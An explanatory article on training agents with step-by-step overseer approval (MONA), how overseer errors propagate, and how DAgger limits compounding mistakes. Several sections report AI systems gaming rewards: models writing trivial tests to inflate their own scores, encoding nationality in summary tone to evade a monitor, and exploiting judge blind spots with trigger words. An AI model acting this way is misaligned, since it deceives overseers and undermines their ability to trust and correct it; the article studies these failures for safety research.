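# Recovery from overseer mistakes in agents trained on noisy step-by-step approval

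## Training by step-by-step approval and the dispute over its errors

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website. Developers usually train an agent by letting it finish the task and rewarding the result. Under step-by-step approval, an overseer, either a person or another AI model, instead scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Overseers misjudge some actions, and the agent learns those misjudgements in training. Researchers disagree about whether this produces an agent whose actions all look sensible but which never gets anything done, or one that occasionally makes a mistake, notices it, and goes back.

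### One booking, three training signals

When an agent books a table on a restaurant's website, the *state* is the information it has at a given moment, here the page on the screen and the record of what it has done so far. A *step* is one unit of behaviour that gets its own judgement, such as a click. The *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent picks a step in each state; in current agents, a large language model serves as the policy. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and steps in one attempt. A *reward* is a number that training assigns to what the agent did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

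Suppose the agent starts on the home page, clicks "Menu", goes back, clicks "Book", picks a time and confirms. Two of these five steps, clicking "Menu" and going back, add nothing to the booking. How much credit should the click on "Menu" get?

With an outcome reward, the trainers check only whether the booking exists. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every step of an attempt the same credit. A successful booking therefore reinforces the wasted click along with the useful ones. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to using one final reward to estimate the value of each step. Over many attempts, the click on "Menu" should still become less common, because attempts that contain it run out of time more often, but this signal is weak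 and gets weaker as tasks get longer.

Trainers can instead score every step and train the policy to maximise the sum. The click on "Menu" is then credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Much recent work on agents takes this approach. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), for example, trains a scoring model on pairs of better and worse attempts, then combines its step scores with the outcome reward to train the agent.

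The remaining option keeps the step scores but does not add them up. In this approach, called *myopic optimisation*, training reinforces each step by its own score and ignores all later ones. If the overseer approved of the click on "Menu", the policy learns to click "Menu", even though a detour followed.

### The MONA objective

The name MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the method out formally at Google DeepMind, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Their starting point is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. In state $s_i$ the policy $\pi$ should choose the step that maximises

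$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$ for the step that the policy takes in state $s_i$, $T$ is the last step of the task, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the task might continue under the same policy. The sum in brackets includes the reward for a confirmed booking when valuing the click on "Book" that made it possible. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count in this way, and in ordinary reinforcement learning it extends to the end of the task.

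Deleting the sum leaves a horizon of one: the policy maximises $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$ and nothing else. If the only reward came with the confirmed booking, such an agent would learn nothing about the earlier clicks, since all of them earn zero. MONA therefore adds a term, and the policy maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, $r^A$, is the *approval*, which is the overseer's estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. On the restaurant's home page, $r^I$ is zero whatever the agent clicks, so the training signal comes only from approval. A careful overseer gives "Book" a high score and "Menu" a low one. In practice, a single score may cover both terms.

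The resulting agent can still follow a long plan, but the plan comes from a different source. In the Alignment Forum blog post that introduced the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from adding up future rewards, from "foresight-via-reward", which someone puts into the score by thinking ahead. MONA keeps only the second, so the overseer may not wait to see how a step turns out before scoring it. They may study the step for as long as they like, ask the agent to justify it, or even run a prediction market on it.

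Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the trajectory, while a MONA agent has no such incentive beyond the current step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of that step, for instance by making a human rater believe that the step will turn out well.

Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by arranging, several steps ahead, for the overseer to be fooled, but nothing later in the trajectory corrects a wrong approval. With an outcome reward and a time limit, needless clicks on "Menu" make some attempts fail, so training slowly discourages them regardless of what the overseer thought. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to click until an overseer scores the click lower.

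### Why anyone would give up outcome reward

The reason is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well under the training signal but is not what the designer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues worry most about multi-step reward hacking, where an early step makes it possible for a later one to collect the reward. Each step can look harmless, and a capable agent might find schemes that no human would recognise.

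One MONA experiment shows the mechanism in two steps. A language model first turns a description of a programming problem into test cases, and it is scored on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. It then writes code and is scored on how many of its own tests the code passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests and trivial code, which got a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, better tests. When trained with MONA on the same scores, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Writing easy tests increases the reward only in the second step, and MONA doesn't use that reward to train the first step.

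In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The MONA model's performance stayed at about the level it could reach without nationality.

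The drawback is that the agent will not learn good plans whose merit no overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, where a clever plan that nobody understands might be a disaster, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

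### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, before language-model agents existed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent. It would estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after long thought, then take the action with the highest expected rating. He contrasted it with an agent that pursues a goal. He expected its failures to be mild, because an overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a listless agent and soon notice. Farquhar and colleagues describe his aim as similar to theirs and present MONA as a formal version that can be studied experimentally. Christiano's agent predicts ratings each time it acts, whereas a MONA agent learns from ratings during training.

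In between, the idea was called process-based supervision. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a scheme he learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who got it mainly from Christiano. The AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step. Now and then the trainers pause everything before the step takes effect, judge how reasonable it looks, and update the model. The update applies only to what the AI did since its previous step. Byrnes later added "MONA" to his title because he thought the two ideas were the same.

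The term "process supervision" can be confusing because it also refers to training models on mathematics problems with step-level scores, which researchers had done since 2022. Farquhar and colleagues keep the step-level scores but require that outcomes not influence them and that later scores not count toward earlier steps.

### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Shah

In a comment on the blog post, included in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what MONA would look like for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. He sketched a training run with a trillion elementary actions. For each action, one model would argue for it, another would argue against it, and a third would judge, all without seeing what the action led to. He objected that training would "produce actions that look good to the judges but aren't actually useful". He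 suggested that this problem might fade above some level of ability, or might be avoided by using copies of the agent with more time to think as judges.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, first questioned the premise. Kokotajlo seemed to have a fairly weak agent in mind, and Shah saw no reason to expect such an agent to outwit its judge. He did agree that overseers make mistakes. In his example, from the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu" when the task is to book a table. The agent should then go back, and the overseer should approve that. The next step is to click "Book", and the overseer, who can see the history of the attempt, should not immediately repeat the mistake. Shah found it plausible that this training would produce "a somewhat inefficient agent that sometimes randomly clicks the wrong links", but not a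 useless one.

That is a modest claim, since Shah explicitly took no position on how this agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. He also recommended changing the set-up so that the overseer sees the page a click leads to and judges larger blocks of behaviour at once. Kokotajlo thanked him and, without either of them discussing the restaurant again, asked why companies were not already using the method if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about companies, but said that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that there was too little serious reward hacking at the time to make that tradeoff worthwhile.

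Shah and Kokotajlo were picturing different mistakes. Shah's overseer has a lapse of attention, which could happen at any step. Kokotajlo's judges face a policy that training pushes towards whatever they overrate, so the mistakes that matter are the ones the agent can find again. Farquhar and colleagues concede part of this in the post, writing that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its plan seem as good as possible when it is judged. In the programming experiment, they sometimes caught their model writing code that merely listed the expected answer to each test. They count on single-step hacking being "more likely going to result in useless behavior", which they regard as the more benign way to fail. It is benign for safety, but the agent still doesn't complete its task.

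Byrnes had already given a reason why honest and careful judges might not be enough. An agent deep in a long project has information that its overseer lacks. For example, an agent designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its bolts. To reward the right proposal, the overseer must pick it out from thousands of similar ones that lead nowhere, which may take nearly as much work as redoing the project. Byrnes doubted that an agent trained this way could get anything significant done. He was thinking of far more capable systems, built in a particular way, and allowed that the method might not limit what the AI of 2023 could do. His argument has little force for a task on a restaurant's website, where the overseer can see everything the agent sees, but it matters more for tasks that run for days.

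### What the reply assumes

Shah's example works only if the agent can undo the mistake. In a browser, the agent can go back a page, and opening a menu has no lasting effect. But a click that cancels the customer's existing reservation on a fully booked night may lead to a *dead end*, a state from which the task can no longer succeed, no matter how good later judgements are.

The overseer must also notice the mistake. Once the menu is open, the overseer has to score going back higher than scrolling through the starters. An overseer who approved "Menu" while briefly distracted will probably do this. One who approved it because reading the menu seemed a sensible way to prepare may well approve the scrolling for the same reason.

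The agent is then back on the home page, facing the choice it got wrong, and it can recover only if the overseer doesn't repeat the mistake. Repeated judgements average out an *independent error*, which is drawn afresh each time, but not a *persistent error*, which recurs whenever the same situation comes up. If the overseer persistently prefers "Menu" but judges correctly that the agent should go back, the agent could shuttle between the two pages until its time runs out.

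The overseer follows the agent during training, as in Shah's story, but the finished agent acts alone. It will go back from the menu page only if its policy has learned to, which normally requires that it reached similar pages in training and that someone scored its choices there.

### Making "useless" and "recovers" measurable

Testing the dispute experimentally requires definitions of a good step and a wrong step. Let $d(s)$ be the smallest number of steps that would complete the task from state $s$. On the restaurant's home page, $d$ is three, because the agent must click "Book", pick a time and confirm. A good step lowers $d$ by one. A wrong step leaves $d$ unchanged or raises it, as clicking "Menu" raises it to four. In a dead end, $d$ is infinite.

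An agent *recovers* from a wrong step if, within a fixed number of further steps, it reaches a state closer to completion than the one where it went wrong. Getting back to the home page is not enough, because otherwise an agent that shuttles between two pages would count as recovering every time. The recovery rate is the share of wrong steps from which the agent recovers. Experimenters can make a wrong click themselves and then hand control to the agent, instead of waiting for it to make a mistake.

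An agent is *useless* if, within a set budget of steps, it completes no more tasks than it did before the approval training. It is *inefficient* if it completes more tasks than before but takes more steps than it needs, such as five for a booking that requires three. An inefficient agent becomes useless if the budget is tight enough. Shah left open the separate question of how an approval-trained agent compares with an outcome-trained one.

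An agent can also perform badly without hacking its reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval with a learned, imperfect overseer in a small grid-world game. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the short training may explain the shortfall as much as the overseer's errors do. No published experiment seems to have trained web agents on noisy human approval of single steps and then measured recovery, so the argument from the restaurant example has not been tested directly.

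## Which overseer mistakes the agent learns

Suppose the booking agent reaches the restaurant's home page thousands of times during training. Each time it clicks either "Book" or "Menu", and the overseer approves or rejects the click. Under myopic optimisation, nothing later in the attempt affects the click's score, so training favours the link that earns more approval on average, provided the agent keeps trying both. A single mistaken approval has little effect unless others shift the average in the same direction.

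### Slips that average out

Say a perfectly attentive overseer would score "Book" 1 and "Menu" 0, and the real overseer gets each judgement wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. "Book" then earns $1-e$ on average and "Menu" earns $e$, so the expected gap between them is

$$(1-e)-e = 1-2e$$

An error rate of 20% shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.6, and an error rate of 40% shrinks it to 0.2. "Book" has the higher average score as long as $e$ is below one half. At one half the scores carry no information, and above it the agent learns to click "Menu".

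A smaller gap takes more judgements to detect. After $n$ judgements of each link, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2e(1-e)/n}$. For the gap to be twice that size, which puts "Book" ahead roughly 98% of the time, the overseer must judge each link about

$$n \approx \frac{8e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times. That comes to 4 judgements per link at an error rate of 20%, 11 at 30%, 48 at 40% and 198 at 45%.

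The closest experiments come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A language model answers a maths or programming question, and an automatic checker, called the verifier, marks the whole answer right or wrong. Researchers can corrupt the marks on purpose and see what the model learns. Each answer gets only its own score, as each step does under MONA, so the same arithmetic applies. However, a whole answer is a much bigger unit than a click.

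Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems with GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results of all its attempts together with probability $p$. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its training signal, so the average signal shrinks to $1-2p$ times its full size. On held-out problems, the model scored 0.890 after clean training. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, noise of 30% lowered it by about two, and noise of 40% or more lowered it substantially. The test set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of nearly three points.

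Flipping the marks on individual attempts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At 10% noise, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. This is probably because GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group. If all eight attempts are right, the model learns nothing from the group, but one flipped mark makes a good attempt look far worse than the others. An overseer whose attention varies from one approval to the next produces this more harmful kind of noise.

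### Lenient and strict overseers

Overseers rarely err equally in both directions. Some let too much through, and others reject good steps. In general the gap between the two links is

$$J = \Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{right step}) - \Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong step})$$

and the agent learns the right step if $J$ is positive, meaning that the overseer approves right steps more often than wrong ones. With equal error rates $J$ is just $1-2e$. An overseer who approves 95% of right steps and 80% of wrong ones still teaches the right step, slowly, with $J=0.15$. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. If 95% of the agent's steps are wrong, an overseer who rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but $J$ is zero and the agent learns nothing.

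In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for GRPO and tested them on Python problems. They flipped the marks of individual attempts at fixed rates and trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,410 updates, five times per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| False approvals | False rejections | $J$ | Solved after training |
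|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved wherever $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was just below zero. In the theory, noise with a positive $J$ slows learning without changing the final result. The runs were too short to confirm that, since the noisier ones were still behind when training stopped.

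At the same $J$ of 0.3, false approvals hurt more than false rejections, and Rad and colleagues' formula may explain why. GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in the group, so the push towards right answers is $J$ divided by that spread. When only 13% of attempts are right, the strict checker approves about 4% of them and the lenient one about 74%. The spread is more than twice as large under the lenient checker, so the push is less than half as strong. A new agent that gets most clicks wrong should therefore learn faster from a strict overseer than from an equally informative lenient one.

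Other training set-ups tolerate random noise less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes one in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that such a penalty makes the policy settle at a compromise between its original behaviour and maximising the reward, so a weaker signal lowers the final result and extra training may not make up the difference.

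### Working out the right step from a tally

Designers can also do the averaging explicitly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, keep a separate tally for every step in every state. Let $C$ be the probability that a judgement is right and $\Delta$ the number of approvals minus the number of rejections. The probability that the step is right is then

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

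The formula is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. A right step wins approval with probability $C$ and a wrong one with probability $1-C$, so each approval multiplies the odds that the step is right by $C/(1-C)$ and each rejection divides them by the same factor. With $C=0.8$ that factor is 4. Three net approvals bring the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%, and so do ten approvals with seven rejections. If the overseer is right only 55% of the time, the factor drops to about 1.22 and the same confidence takes 21 net approvals. A right step then gains on average only one net approval per ten judgements, so the overseer would have to judge it about 210 times, compared with five times at $C=0.8$.

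Griffith and colleagues combine this estimate with what the agent learns from ordinary reward. They tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. Even when the teacher commented on every move and was right only 55% of the time, the agent did better in both games than one that learned only from the game's reward. Other methods, which converted the comments into extra reward, gained less from this teacher. Under one of them, when comments were rare or unreliable, Pac-Man moved back and forth between two adjacent squares until the ghost came near. A booking agent that keeps moving between the home page and the menu would be failing in much the same way.

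The method needs a reasonable estimate of $C$. When Griffith and colleagues set it to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, the comments barely helped. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes an algorithm that instead estimates $C$ for each trainer as it learns. In simulations, a trainer who was always wrong became as useful as one who was always right, because the algorithm learned to invert the advice.

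All of this assumes that the overseer knows the right answer and sometimes fails to convey it. If the overseer mistakenly believes that the agent should begin by reading the menu, the formula gives "Menu" a probability of 98% after three approvals, and further approvals raise it more.

### Mistakes that come back every time

Two overseers with the same error rate can produce very different agents. For example, one overseer might get a random 10% of judgements wrong, while another is always right on 90% of pages and always wrong on the other 10%. With enough training, the first overseer's agent chooses correctly on every page. The second overseer's agent learns the wrong step on one page in ten, because $J$ is −1 on those pages even though its average across all pages is high.

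That comparison assumes the agent learns about each page separately. A neural network applies what it learns on one page to similar pages, so correct approvals there may still outweigh isolated mistakes. Lv and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the marks on every attempt at 40% of maths questions. Their model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard maths test, compared with 76% with clean marks. A different model collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, so this tolerance varies. Mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern are harder to outweigh. If the overseer approves of choosing "Menu" because looking around first seems thorough, the agent will get that approval on every restaurant's site and learn to look around first everywhere.

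The number of available steps also matters. Suppose a page offers 20 wrong options, and each has a 5% chance, independently, of being one that the overseer always approves. The probability that at least one of them is such an option is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With 100 wrong options, it rises above 99%. The overseer may be right about 19 of the 20, but one wrongly approved option is enough for the agent to learn a mistake.

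Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose the right step is worth 1 and every wrong step 0, and each option's score has a fixed, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single wrong option has an 8% chance of outscoring the right one. With 20 wrong options, the chance that at least one outscores the right one is about 45%. The highest-scoring options in a long list therefore tend to be ones the overseer overrates.

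The agent doesn't need to intend to find these options. It tries many steps during training, and approval makes a step more likely, so the agent tries it more often and collects more approval. A wrong step that the agent tries once in a thousand visits adds almost nothing to the overseer's measured error rate at the start, but it can become the agent's usual behaviour. If the overseer always approves both "Book" and one wrong link, approval alone can't separate them. Rad and colleagues prove that, in their model of GRPO, when several answers earn equal reward, the one the model favoured at the start wins. Applied to steps, this means that a persistent overseer mistake does the most harm when it approves a step the agent already tends to take.

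### Experiments with mistakes the model can find

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors of 20% or 50% in one direction slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. In another run, the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", right or wrong. The model learned to open with that word and improved for a while, but it levelled off at 64% correct, whereas training with the perfect checker reached 86%. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

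The outcomes differed because each word came with different behavior. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly. The model rewarded for "python" began writing a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, which compares the true success of answers containing the trigger with that of the model's other answers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative one tended to disappear before they did any harm.

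A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that also accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted such errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed all the answers the same way.

Persistent false rejections did less damage when the model could get around them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its answers with repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both still learned the sums. An agent can't get around the rejections if the overseer always rejects the only action that works, such as clicking "Book" when no other link leads to a reservation.

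In some other experiments, the faults arose without anyone planting them. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These agents are useless in the sense Kokotajlo meant, because they win the judge's approval and accomplish nothing. Models that score individual reasoning steps are vulnerable too. When researchers used one as the reward for whole answers, a small model's accuracy on primary-school maths problems fell from 71% to 31%.

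A stronger judge led to better results when Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. They did only one training run with each judge, so the exact gap is uncertain.

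Some persistent errors do limited harm because they are hard to exploit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model with wrong answer keys that stayed wrong every time the question came up. When every key was wrong, accuracy ended 8 to 10 points below clean training, and even 10% wrong keys lowered it by 1.5 points. The loss may have been limited because a wrong key approves only one particular wrong answer. A correction designed for random noise didn't help, even when it was given the true error rate.

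Zhu and Kang took the wrong keys from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model found them easy to match. It earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys and explored less, which Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop". This counts against Kokotajlo's suggestion of using copies of the agent as judges. A copy with extra thinking time may catch some mistakes, but it is likely to share the agent's habits, and training amplifies shared mistakes faster than any others.

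Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. They checked and corrected 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. Ordinary labelling mistakes can therefore reduce accuracy even when nobody designed them for a model to exploit.

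Together, the experiments support Shah on lapses of attention and Kokotajlo on judges with exploitable blind spots. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. But of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most of them on maths, and none trained an agent through a long task.

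### How an approval model makes slips permanent

People can't judge every click in a training run with millions of them. Developers would more likely collect a limited number of human judgements, train an *approval model* to predict them, and use it to score the agent. A person who wrongly approved a click on "Menu" one day might reject it the next, but an approval model trained on that wrong judgement may learn it and give "Menu" the same high score every time.

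Suppose five people judge each link, each is independently wrong 20% of the time, and the approval model learns the majority verdict. The majority will be wrong on about 5.8% of links. On a page with 20 wrong links, the chance that the model always approves at least one of them is about 70%, although no person had a fixed bias. Querying the model a thousand times doesn't help, because its verdict on each link comes from the same five votes every time.

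A real approval model generalises across similar pages instead of memorising each link separately. This removes some isolated slips but spreads any misjudgement that many labellers share. The model also has to guess about pages nobody labelled, and training pushes the agent towards the guesses that are too generous. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a step-scoring model trained in advance becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning proceeds. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. An approval model that scored well before the agent's training could therefore be much less accurate by the end.

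Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading language models together gave about as much information as two independent votes. Occasional access to a reliable judge can help more. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger word and also learned to do the sums.

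The equivalent for the booking agent would be to have people rejudge the steps that the current policy takes most often on the pages it reaches. This would correct an occasional labelling mistake that the approval model had learned, but not a belief that the labellers share, such as that a sensible customer reads the menu first.

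## Why errors grow along a task and how DAgger limits them

A wrong click wastes a step and also affects which page the agent sees next. Suppose the trained booking agent takes a wrong step 1% of the time on the pages a competent customer would visit. If it stayed on those pages for a 50-step task, it would make half a mistake on average. But one mistake can take it to a page unlike any it saw in training, where its error rate may be far above 1%. This difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it reaches when it acts is called *covariate shift*.

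The exact results on covariate shift come from *imitation learning*, where a policy learns by copying an expert instead of from approval. In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trainers record the expert doing the task and train the policy to predict the expert's step in each recorded state.

### How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert it copies. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy's step differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits. The policy's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

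Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Assume the worst, that the agent is lost after its first mistake and pays the full cost of 1 for that step and every later one. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of a mistake at step $t$, the expected extra cost is at most

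$$T\varepsilon_1+(T-1)\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_T \;\le\; T(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T)=T^2\varepsilon$$

The last equality holds because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil.

With $T=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 25, half of the maximum loss of 50 steps. The loss reaches this bound only if all the mistakes fall on the first step, so that the agent goes wrong there half the time and loses all 50 steps. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, it loses 10.9 steps on average. Doubling the task to 100 steps more than triples the average loss, to 37.2 steps.

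Errors can actually grow along a task, and the growth is not just the result of a loose bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which a predictor errs at rate $\varepsilon$ when given the correct previous output. When it must use its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives about 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps at $\varepsilon$ = 1%, compared with 0.5 if the errors did not compound.

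Ross and colleagues also saw a cloned policy get stuck in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and often stayed there, because no demonstration showed how to get free. Collecting more demonstrations didn't help, since they all contained the same well-timed jumps.

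A policy's record of its own earlier actions can also mislead it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from human drivers that whoever braked a moment ago is usually still braking. Once the car brakes by mistake, it tends to keep braking because it has just braked. A web agent that reads its own history could get stuck in a similar way. After three pages of starters and desserts, its history looks like that of a customer who wants to read the menu, so the agent may keep reading it.

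### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy. It collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert does the task a few times, and the trainers fit a first policy to the recorded steps.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and the trainers save every state it reaches.
3. The expert says which step they would take in each of those states. The answers serve only as training data and don't change what the agent did.
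4. The trainers add the answers to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the booking agent opens the menu in step 2, the expert says in step 3 that it should go back. A competent customer's demonstration would not contain this *recovery step*, because the customer would never have opened the menu.

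Because DAgger keeps the old answers, each new policy has to do well on all the states collected so far. Trainers can also let the expert take some steps in early rounds, since a bad first policy may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never visit. In the Mario experiment, halving the expert's share of the steps each round worked slightly better than giving the policy every step after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional steps freed Mario from obstacles, so the data contained fewer near-identical pictures of him stuck.

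In a Mario game, an agent trained with DAgger learned to free itself when it got stuck. In a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, a driver trained by cloning a human expert kept falling off no matter how many laps the expert recorded, while the DAgger driver never fell off after 15 rounds of training. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting recognition task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%, because the policy's previous guess was only a small part of the input for the next one, so mistakes had less effect on later inputs.

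In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. Each policy learned from 26,373 labels, so the comparison separates the effect of which states the teacher labels from the effect of having more labels. A policy trained only on labels from the teacher's own attempts succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, compared with 87.8% when the labels included states the student had reached. The teacher was a trained policy that could see every object, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a fallible person as the teacher.

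### What recoverability adds

How much DAgger can help depends on how costly one mistake is when good steps follow it. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. This is the task's *recoverability*, and a low $u$ means that mistakes are cheap to repair. If a policy differs from the expert at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states *the policy itself* visits, its extra cost is at most

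$$uT\varepsilon$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine that the policy starts the task and the expert finishes it, then move the handover later one step at a time. Each move replaces one expert step with a policy step. This matters only if the two would act differently, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$, and then it adds at most $u$ to the total cost. After $T$ moves, the policy does the whole task, and the total cost has risen by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

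In the booking task, we can measure the agent by the number of steps it takes to book the table. Clicking "Menu" adds two steps, the click itself and going back, so $u=2$. With $T=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, DAgger's bound is 1, compared with 25 for cloning. If a mistake can add ten steps, the bound is 5. If a wrong click can lead to a dead end, $u$ approaches 50 and the bound approaches 25. DAgger then guarantees no more than cloning does, because even the expert couldn't recover from the dead end.

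A single disastrous link makes $u$ large, because $u$ measures the worst available mistake. The handover argument also holds if we replace $u$ with the average loss from the mistakes the policy actually makes. Suppose nine in ten of these mistakes lose 2 steps each and the tenth leads to a dead end that loses 25. The average is 4.3 steps, and the expected loss over the task is about 2.2 steps, more than half of it from dead ends. Preventing the irreversible mistakes would therefore help more than preventing all the others.

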